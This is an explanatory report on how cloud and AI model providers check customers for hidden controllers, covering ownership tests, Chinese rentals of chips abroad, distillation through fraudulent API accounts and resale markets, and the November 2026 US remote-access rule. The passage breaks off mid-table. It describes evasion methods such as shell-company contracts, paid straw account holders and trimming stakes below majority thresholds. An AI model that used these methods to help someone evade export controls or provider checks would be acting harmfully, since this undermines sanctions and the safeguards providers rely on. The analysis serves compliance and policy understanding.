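# Know-your-customer duties of cloud and AI model providers toward hidden controllers

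## What is a hidden controller, and what does checking a customer involve?

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power. A model provider is a company that sells access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model running on its own or rented servers. A customer of either may be acting for a hidden controller, a person or organisation that directs the use of an account without appearing as the customer. Providers usually look for hidden controllers through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which they identify a customer, verify the identity and keep it under review. Banks in the United States have had customer identification duties since 2003, according to a legal briefing published by Mondaq (2024), and in 2021 the US government set out to place similar duties on cloud providers.

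That effort began with cyberattacks. Foreign attackers were renting American servers to steal data, spy and strike at US infrastructure, and investigators lost track of them because they could easily switch servers. AI chips later raised a different problem. US export rules restrict the sale of certain advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and some other countries, but a company can use a chip without possessing it by renting capacity in somebody else's data centre, which lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the law on remote access through third countries was less settled until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule on it.

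### How computing power and model access are sold

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) defines cloud services as shared computing resources, including processing, storage and networking, that customers use on demand without owning the hardware (*Cloud Services Market Investigation*, 2025). AI developers often rent these resources because of cost. They train and run the most advanced models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips and that few companies can afford to build (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024).

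The simplest way to buy is to open a direct account on the provider's website. A customer gives a name, an email address and a payment card, and can start work within minutes, sometimes on a free trial. Larger buyers negotiate an enterprise contract, which may include a commitment to spend a set sum or discounts for volume. The law firm Mills & Reeve lists both terms among the things that keep customers with one provider. Salespeople and lawyers on both sides talk before signing, so the provider usually knows far more about an enterprise customer than about someone who signed up with a card.

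Model providers sell much of their access through an API, the software interface that customers' programs use to send requests to a model. Each request carries a key, in effect a long password, which identifies the account but not the person who wrote the request. In 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described a check on organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Singh (2025) reported that the organisation had to supply a government-issued ID from a supported country, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Such an ID links the organisation to one person but does not show who owns the organisation. For its Daybreak programme, which covers work on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, OpenAI may vet an enterprise through an organisation-level intake instead of an individual identity check. Even after verification,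 OpenAI requires separate review or approval for some models and features.

Resellers are businesses that buy computing power or model access and sell it on, so a provider may have one account with perhaps hundreds of users behind it. According to Mondaq's briefing, foreign resellers of US cloud services generally do not track who their customers are. The US identification rule for cloud providers that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 defines a foreign reseller as any foreign person who opens an account to provide the service "in whole or in part" to a third party (Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, 2024, *Cloud Services Compliance*). On that wording, a company that passes on even a small part of what it rents would count.

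A customer can also stand between the provider and the end user without reselling computing power, by renting servers, training a model on them and giving the finished model to a client. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November 2026 rule applies to customers who train or provide models for companies in restricted countries (Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China).

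### The parties behind an account

In a one-person start-up the same individual fills every role. In larger arrangements four parties can differ:

- The account holder is the person or company that signed the contract.
- The legal owner is whoever the share register names as the holder of the company's shares.
- The beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the register.
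- The end user is whoever runs programs on the rented machines or puts the model's answers to use.

The account holder, its owners and the end users can be different people or companies for legitimate reasons. When the subsidiary of a family-owned manufacturer opens an account for its engineers, the subsidiary holds the account, the parent company is the legal owner, members of the family are the beneficial owners and the engineers are the end users.

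A hidden controller need not be any of the four. A beneficial owner is by definition a human being, while the party directing an account may be a company or a ministry, and may hold no shares. For example, a client that pays all of a small company's bills and decides what work it does can direct the company's account by contract alone, and a perfect record of shareholders would not reveal the client. Most end users are not controllers either, since the thousands of people who use an app built on an AI model have no say over the developer's account.

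One documented case of control without formal ownership comes from sanctions enforcement. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* reports that in 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office blocked Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust holding over $1 billion. The office had concluded that Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch under US sanctions, kept an interest in the trust through a complex series of legal structures and front persons.

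### Shells, fronts and nominees

Many of the terms used to describe concealed ownership come from work against money laundering. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) is a joint study by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards in that field, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. It defines a shell company as one with no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees, and a front company as a fully functioning business that disguises illicit financial activity. A shelf company is one that its founders register and leave dormant so that a later user can acquire a company that is already some years old. For a seller of computing power, a slightly broader sense of "front" is more useful, covering any company that deals with a supplier in its own name while concealing the party it acts for.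 Both a shell company and an operating business, such as a software firm with fifty staff, can be fronts in this sense.

Nominees are people who lend their names. A formal nominee is typically a professional who is paid to act as a director or hold shares for a client. Informal nominees, or "straw men", are spouses, children, other relatives and business associates. Nominees appeared in a large majority of the 106 cases that FATF and the Egmont Group analysed. Shell companies were also a key feature, while front companies were less common. Most schemes also involved a professional such as a lawyer, an accountant or a company formation agent. The analysts judged about half of these professionals complicit and the rest unwitting or careless.

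Those proportions may not carry over to computing, because the cases concern people hiding money. A shell company with no employees can hold a bank balance without looking odd, but it would look odd ordering a thousand AI chips. A barred user therefore has more reason to work through a real business with a believable need for computing power, and that kind of front is harder to spot.

Lawful businesses also use limited liability companies and nominee directors, and appointing a nominee is legal in most countries. A group may put each project in its own company so that one failure does not endanger the others. A buyer may form a new company to keep an acquisition quiet until the deal is done, and a wealthy family may want privacy. A provider that turned away every customer with a layered structure would therefore lose a lot of legitimate business. In March 2026 the US Treasury issued guidance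 that, as Jenner & Block report it, treats an unnecessarily complex structure "without a discernible legitimate purpose" as a warning sign. The provider has to judge what is unnecessary, and the customer will usually have an explanation.

### The steps of a check

A check begins with what customers say about themselves. A US bank must obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers would require a name and address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account. An IP address identifies an internet connection and, unlike a passport, can show roughly where the person using the account is, unless that person has routed the connection through another country.

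The supplier then checks these details against outside evidence. A bank normally asks an individual for an unexpired government ID and a company for a document such as its articles of incorporation. It can also compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database. The bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, which is well short of certainty. A customer's written assurance counts for little by itself. The Chicago investment firm IPI Partners had a written statement that one investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions, but in 2025 it paid about $11.5 million to settle with the Treasury, which found that the firm's staff knew Kerimov was the source of the money.

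A supplier learns little from proof that a company customer exists, because almost anyone can form a company. The supplier also has to find out who owns it. US banks have had to collect beneficial owners' identities since 2016, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues that cloud providers could readily get the same information, since companies will already have assembled it for their banks. This is persuasive for honest customers, but a front company may give the cloud provider the same false information it gave its bank.

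How thoroughly to check a customer depends on risk. A bank considers the kinds of account it offers, how customers open them, what identifying information is available, and its own size, location and customer base. It must compare names with government lists of suspected terrorists, and it may ask more of certain customers or for certain products. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers concentrate on the few customers building frontier AI systems, which would spare everyone else most of the burden. The risk also depends on the customer's purpose. A cloud provider can ask customers what they plan to do, but *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* acknowledges that the answers are hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

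Ownership and use both change after an account opens, so the provider has to keep monitoring the customer. Cloud customers rarely leave their provider (the CMA found that under 1% switch providers or use several, according to Mills & Reeve), so an opening check can become outdated over many years. Providers hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a very large model and how much computing it has used. These records don't show what data went into the model or for whom the customer is training it.

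Finally, the supplier must be ready to refuse customers. A US bank's written procedures should cover when to turn a customer away, what a customer may do while verification is pending, when to close an account after verification fails, and when to file a suspicious activity report. Access during verification deserves more thought in computing than in banking, because a bank can often freeze or recover money, whereas a customer with two weeks of provisional access to a large cluster of chips may already have trained its model and left.

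### A worked example

Suppose a company in Singapore applies to rent AI chips. The founder holds 45% of its shares, company X holds 30% and company Y holds 25%. A Chinese group owns all of X and 60% of Y, and a contract gives the group the right to appoint the Singapore company's sole director. Every document and name in the application is genuine. Whether the group counts as the customer's controller depends on the test used.

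| Test | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the shares down each chain | (30% × 100%) + (25% × 60%) = 30% + 15% | The group holds 45% |
| Count every majority-owned link in full | 30% + 25% | The group holds 55% |
| Ask who has control | The group appoints the director | The group controls the customer, whatever the shares |
| Look for individuals with 25% or more | The founder has 45%; no individual behind the group reaches 25% | Only the founder |

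The first two results differ because multiplication measures the group's share of the dividends, while counting majority links in full measures the share of votes it controls. If the Singapore company pays out $100 in dividends, X receives $30 and passes all of it up, and Y receives $25 and passes up $15, so the group ends with $45. But because the group holds 60% of Y, it can outvote Y's other shareholders and decide how Y casts its entire 25%. Together with X's 30%, that gives the group 55% of the votes in the Singapore company. US sanctions law counts majority links in full, with a threshold of 50%.

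Under the second test, a small sale can sharply lower the group's figure. Suppose the group cuts its holding in Y from 60% to 49%. Under multiplication, the group's share falls only from 45% to 42.25%. Under the vote-counting test, Y no longer counts at all, so the figure falls from 55% to 30%. A group with good lawyers would see that it gives up little by making that sale, particularly if the buyer were a friend.

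The control test avoids this problem, because the group could sell every share it has in X and Y and still choose the director. BIS moves partly toward this test in its November 2026 rule. It expects exporters to keep records of whether a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly "owned or controlled" by companies tied to restricted countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The test is hard to apply in practice because share registers, even where they are open, do not list private contracts. The provider will learn of the right to appoint the director only if the customer hands over the agreement or someone reveals it.

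The search for individual owners is the check most like an ordinary bank's, which makes its result the oddest. To hold 25% of the Singapore company through the group's 45% stake, a person would need to own about 56% of the group (25 divided by 45). If the group's shares are widely held, no such person exists, and the provider correctly records the founder as the only owner above the threshold. Besides owners of 25%, the 2024 cloud proposal covers any individual with "substantial control" of the customer, a phrase whose meaning Bombach and colleagues list among the proposal's ambiguities. In the Singapore case, the obvious person to name under that test is the director. The provider would then have the founder and the director on file, both real people with valid passports, but no record of the group that appointed the director.

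## How do barred users reach AI computing and models through others?

The Chinese group in the Singapore example needed a private contract and a cooperative director to stay off the provider's records. Chinese companies that wanted advanced chips have mostly needed neither, because until November 2026 they could generally rent them abroad under their own names. Concealment is more common with AI models. Some American companies refuse to sell access to their models in China, and a large trade there supplies it anyway.

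### Renting chips outside China

The rental trade grew in a gap in the US export rules. In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. In 2025 BIS also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls. Chinese companies therefore appeared free to rent what they could not buy, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now says the 2023 rule covered some of these rentals all along.

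As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. But sales figures are a poor guide to where the chips ended up. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue, while only 1% of the chips are in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most chips booked as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

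Some chips also went on to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, compares the two countries' customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs offices can also classify the same goods differently. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Cloud providers' customer checks cannot stop the use of smuggled chips, because the users don't need a provider.

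The reported rentals are large. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In December 2025 the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, also from the Blackwell family. The National Law Review's lawyers calculate that the November 2026 rule applies from 334 B200s, so Tencent's deal was about 45 times the threshold.

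In the largest known arrangement, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, was to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a local operator, Aolani, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. The equipment was worth more than $2.5 billion, and Aolani had previously run about $100 million of hardware. An operator that grows 25-fold to serve one customer can hardly be independent of that customer, even if the customer owns no shares in it. Nvidia said it had no objection and considered the deal consistent with US export rules.

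Other cases rest on anonymous or official statements. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, TechSpot reports. The White House said that the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, according to Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the matter.

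Some of the companies that rent out computing are also Chinese. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Chinese companies' units outside China may also have been able to buy the chips outright for about a year from May 2025, when the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody has established how many chips were shipped in that time. When the department closed this gap, it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

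The total value of the rental trade is unknown, but SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in the first weeks after the November 2026 rule. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, though they may not have obtained it.

### Distillation through false accounts

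Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Its main public complaint about evasion concerns distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and that some providers sell tools for this. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

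In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On 10 June, it wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Anthropic had counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

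| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic traced the campaign, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Technical details attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | The same kind of details matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request details and infrastructure, plus timing that fitted the company's public product plans |
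| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reuters reported no method |

Anthropic described the evidence behind the February accusations but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The MiniMax case is the most convincing. Anthropic watched that campaign as it ran, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Unrelated customers would be unlikely to do that. OpenAI's actions give some support to the Alibaba case. It suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in the same month over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

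Such a campaign can last for weeks partly because the average account would not stand out by volume alone. The 28.8 million exchanges came to about 1,150 for each of the 25,000 accounts, or roughly 26 a day over the 45 days. A programmer who uses Claude for work could easily send that many, though some accounts presumably sent far more than others.

### What the US government alleges

On 23 April 2026, the White House also accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, made the accusation in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

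The US signals intelligence agency (NSA), civilian cyber defence agency (CISA) and federal police (FBI) published a more detailed version on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

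The agencies also wrote that the Chinese company Moonshot used the American models Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and that MiniMax, another Chinese company, used several Claude and Gemini models for its M2. They described access through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface. They said some aggregators automatically obscure who the user is.

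Parts of the agencies' model lists are odd. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before that period ended. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might account for some of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could use without an OpenAI account because OpenAI published it for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main charge, which fits what Anthropic had already reported, but the model lists need independent support.

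China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless", and a foreign ministry spokeswoman attributed the country's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. The state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. It also quoted the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique which American companies use too. That argument is correct, but it doesn't address the allegation that the companies got access through false accounts. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP, according to its report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

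### The resale market

Others besides Chinese laboratories buy hidden access, and the laboratories are probably a small minority of buyers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), published by Lawfare, describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and pass customers' requests on through accounts registered abroad. The count of six comes from one occupant of the building, interviewed for The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* gives a national figure of tens of thousands of resellers, taken from a Korean newspaper's summary of The Information's work, so the figure is best treated as a sign that there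 are very many resellers.

Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat the reseller market as a tool of a few laboratories. She says most customers are professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay as little as a tenth of the official price. Both descriptions can be true, since a laboratory can be a reseller's largest customer by volume even if most of the reseller's customers are students. Anthropic reported that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

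Resellers get accounts in real people's names as well as in false ones. In Indonesia, where Anthropic offers Claude, Chinese resellers have paid local people about a dollar to open accounts for buyers in China. Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, interviewed a 24-year-old who earned 16,000 rupiah, which she estimated was about 3% of her monthly income, and a student who had recruited about twenty others. Neither knew who would use the accounts. People who open accounts this way are like the "straw men" in the money-laundering studies, but they are paid much less.

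According to DT Next, resellers at the top of the market sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business through shell companies they formed in the United States, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. If that is right, enterprise contract negotiations do not reliably reveal that a customer is a front for someone else.

### Whose identity was hidden

The cases differ in what the seller could have learned by asking the customer a direct question.

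| What was hidden | Reported cases | What the seller had in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: ownership was open, but no rule clearly required a check | ByteDance in Malaysia, Tencent in Japan, INF Tech in Indonesia | A known Chinese tenant |
| The party in control | Shell companies with enterprise contracts, paid Indonesian account holders, the accounts in Anthropic's complaints | A company or person with no visible link to the real user |
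| Only the location | Individuals in China who use their own accounts as if from abroad | The right person in the wrong country |

A duty to ask about ownership would have mainly affected the open cases. The reports on those rentals contain no allegation that the tenant deceived the data centre, and Nvidia knew about ByteDance's plans. OpenAI's suspended customers are also open cases, since OpenAI could identify them as Alibaba affiliates and lawfully serves some Chinese-owned companies outside China. Their case shows that a provider may know who its customer is and still object to what the customer does.

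Where the controller was hidden, a check for beneficial owners would have worked better on companies than on individuals. It might expose a shell company if somebody traced the shareholders honestly, but it would find nothing wrong with the Indonesian student, who really is the person on the ID and has no owner. For an individual's account, the useful question is who is using it.

Disguising one's location is the least documented of the three methods, because a user who succeeds looks like any other foreign customer. Qian cites one possible sign of it: Singapore led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026. Some of that use may come from China, but Singapore's wealth and many regional headquarters could also explain the high rate.

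Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, does not yet fit anywhere in the table because its case may turn out to involve a front, smuggled hardware or neither. Its accusers say it funnelled Nvidia chips to China, and the company says it conducted "legitimate and lawful business", according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. US officials inspected Megaspeed's site that June.

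Qian reports that people may now be buying logs of the questions and answers of resellers' customers, for purposes including model training. A laboratory that bought such logs would get a competitor's outputs without directing an account. None of the checks in the previous section would catch this, because the provider would have no hidden controller to find.

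## What does the US rule of November 2026 require data centres to learn about their customers?

For almost 18 years, BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export. US export rules cover goods, software and technology, and in January 2009 BIS advised, in a passage that WilmerHale quotes, that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not count a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program.

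AI chips made this position harder to maintain. The US government issued BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, to limit China's ability to modernise its military. It covered chips "for an entity" based in China, which left rentals unclear, so the cloud opinions still seemed to apply. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that pointed exporters toward closer scrutiny of data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review (2026). That is enough power for several thousand advanced chips.

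### The licence requirement

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it has bound companies since 19 November 2026 although BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. It adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules.

Under section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable. A restricted company is one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a restricted country. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Katten lists 24 embargoed countries and the National Law Review counts 22, so operators should check the current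 regulations.

The rule can apply to a data centre in any foreign country, including a close US ally, and WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for sites that American companies run abroad. The exporter has to get the licence, but whether it needs one depends on the data centre's customers, so a chip seller has to learn about people with whom it has no contract.

TPP, or total processing performance, is a rating of a chip's speed. It is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. The National Law Review's lawyers worked out how much hardware it takes to pass the limit:

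| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Five racks are a small installation for the rental trade. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was to use in Malaysia would come to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has now formally withdrawn, had a higher limit. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a single buyer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That limit applied to chips delivered to a buyer, whereas the new one applies to the capacity that restricted companies can reach.

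Because TPP measures speed, the limit does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets as much computing as one that rents 8,400 for a month, but only the second is over the limit.

BIS adds up a customer's capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting it between connected sites. Sites count as linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, and digital links are enough. Two sites with 400 H100s each for one Chinese customer would exceed the limit if they were linked, but not if they ran separately.

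The rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator must add together the computing power that different customers rent, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If four unrelated Chinese companies each rent 250 H100s in the same data centre, each has access to about 4 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. Katten advises operators to track capacity per customer group, which would give four totals, all under the limit. But the rule refers to access for "companies" in the plural, so a cautious operator would add the four totals together.

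### Customers who work for someone else

The limit applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, and the word "for" extends the rule to many hidden controllers. BIS explains the word in the preamble, its published commentary on the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. (The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as an executive order requires.) A front company that rents chips in its own name and trains a model for a Chinese client would be a clear case, regardless of who owned the front company.

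Providing models is a much wider category than training them. If a Spanish company rents 1,000 H100s, trains a translation model and sells it around the world, a single client in Shanghai might be enough, on the preamble's wording, to bring the company's data centre under the rule. It is hard to believe that BIS means to count all 1,000 chips as serving that client, but the wording doesn't explain how to divide them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres may have to amend their contracts to get this kind of information, and that their customers may have to do the same with theirs.

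Investors raise a different problem. In the earlier example, a Chinese group has 45% of the Singapore company's dividends, 55% of its votes and the right to appoint its director. If the company does no work for the group, the licence requirement depends on whether the group is its "ultimate parent". Law firms describe this test differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes any company that people or companies in restricted countries own or control, which would easily cover the Singapore company. Holland & Knight stay closer to the regulation's wording on headquarters, but they think BIS may intend "ultimate parent" to depend on control as well as ownership.

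### The duty to check customers

In Note 3 to the new section, BIS requires chip sellers to obtain "sufficient information" about the foreign data centre's KYC checks and to be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether any customer is "subject to direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons located or headquartered in a restricted country, or by persons whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

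This question is broader than the licence requirement. It covers anyone located in a restricted country and sets no minimum stake. A Chinese investor's 20% stake in a Dutch start-up would arguably belong in the data centre's records, even though the start-up's parent is not Chinese and no licence is needed. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A group that cut its stake to 49% to escape a majority test should still appear in these records.

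In practice, an operator outside the United States needs to find out:

- who owns or controls each customer, up to the ultimate parent, and where those owners are
- whether the customer will train or supply models for somebody else, and for whom
- whether the customer will resell the capacity
- how much TPP each customer can reach across linked sites

The operator can measure the TPP and partly check ownership against registers, but it relies mostly on the customer for information about the customer's clients. Katten therefore recommends written statements about the intended use, a ban on resale to restricted companies, and contractual rights to audit the customer and to suspend or end the service.

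If a data centre refuses or is unable to answer the seller's questions, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller therefore gains nothing by not asking, and an operator that protects its customers' privacy too strictly may find it hard to buy chips. The presumption is much less effective against lies, because a front company with a plausible ownership chart can give the operator a complete file to pass to the seller, leaving neither of them with a red flag to resolve.

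BIS also collects ownership information directly for exports to some countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but the exporter must then send BIS a monthly report. According to Greenberg Traurig, the report must identify the ultimate parent of both the recipient and the end user.

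### When customers change

BIS treats a change in the chips' use from permitted to prohibited as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence just as an export does. For example, a Finnish operator might install 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rent 900 of them to a Chinese group's subsidiary. The operator needs a licence for the rental, although the chips have not moved and even if it had no part in the original export. Anyone who ships the chips without a licence must notify the recipient of this condition.

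A change could also happen without any decision by the operator. If a Chinese group bought a Finnish company that already rented 900 H100s, the customer's ultimate parent would become Chinese. An operator that checked ownership only when it signed the contract would not notice.

Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the restriction either. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but under the new section, companies cannot rely on this exemption if they have reason to know of a prohibited use.

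Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to meet the licence requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that they must have a licence by 17 February 2027, and notes that applying by then is not enough. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule does not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that the 12 million limit is a reasonable guide.

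It is also unclear what law an operator would break by missing the deadline. WilmerHale observes that BIS has not identified which prohibition the licence would exempt the operator from. If the chips arrived lawfully and the customer has not changed, no export or change of use takes place in February 2027. The only consequence stated in the rule is that such operators will "face future export restrictions". That may be enough to make a company meet the deadline if it expects to buy newer chips every year or two.

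### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which BIS defines as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The obvious example is the software that picks the next video on TikTok, so the exception is valuable to a company like ByteDance. Any system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations.

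To use the exception, the supplier has to report the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks it has made. A customer's use is hard to check because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a chatbot the next. Large training runs may stand out in a provider's technical data, but for smaller jobs the provider would largely have to rely on what the customer tells it. Katten has also found a contradiction in BIS's text. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but the preamble says operators that serve them need a licence after 90 days. Katten advises operators to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

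### Did the law already forbid some rentals?

In the preamble, BIS also interpreted its October 2023 rule, now section 744.23(a)(3) of the regulations. It wrote that the control on chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country "has never been limited" to chips that the entity receives. In BIS's view, the control also covers shipments on the entity's behalf, including when the entity is the real purchaser or remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power.

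The 50% test depends on a customer's share of the site, whereas the new limit depends on the amount of computing power. They can give opposite answers:

| Data centre | Used by a Chinese company | Over 50% of the site? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
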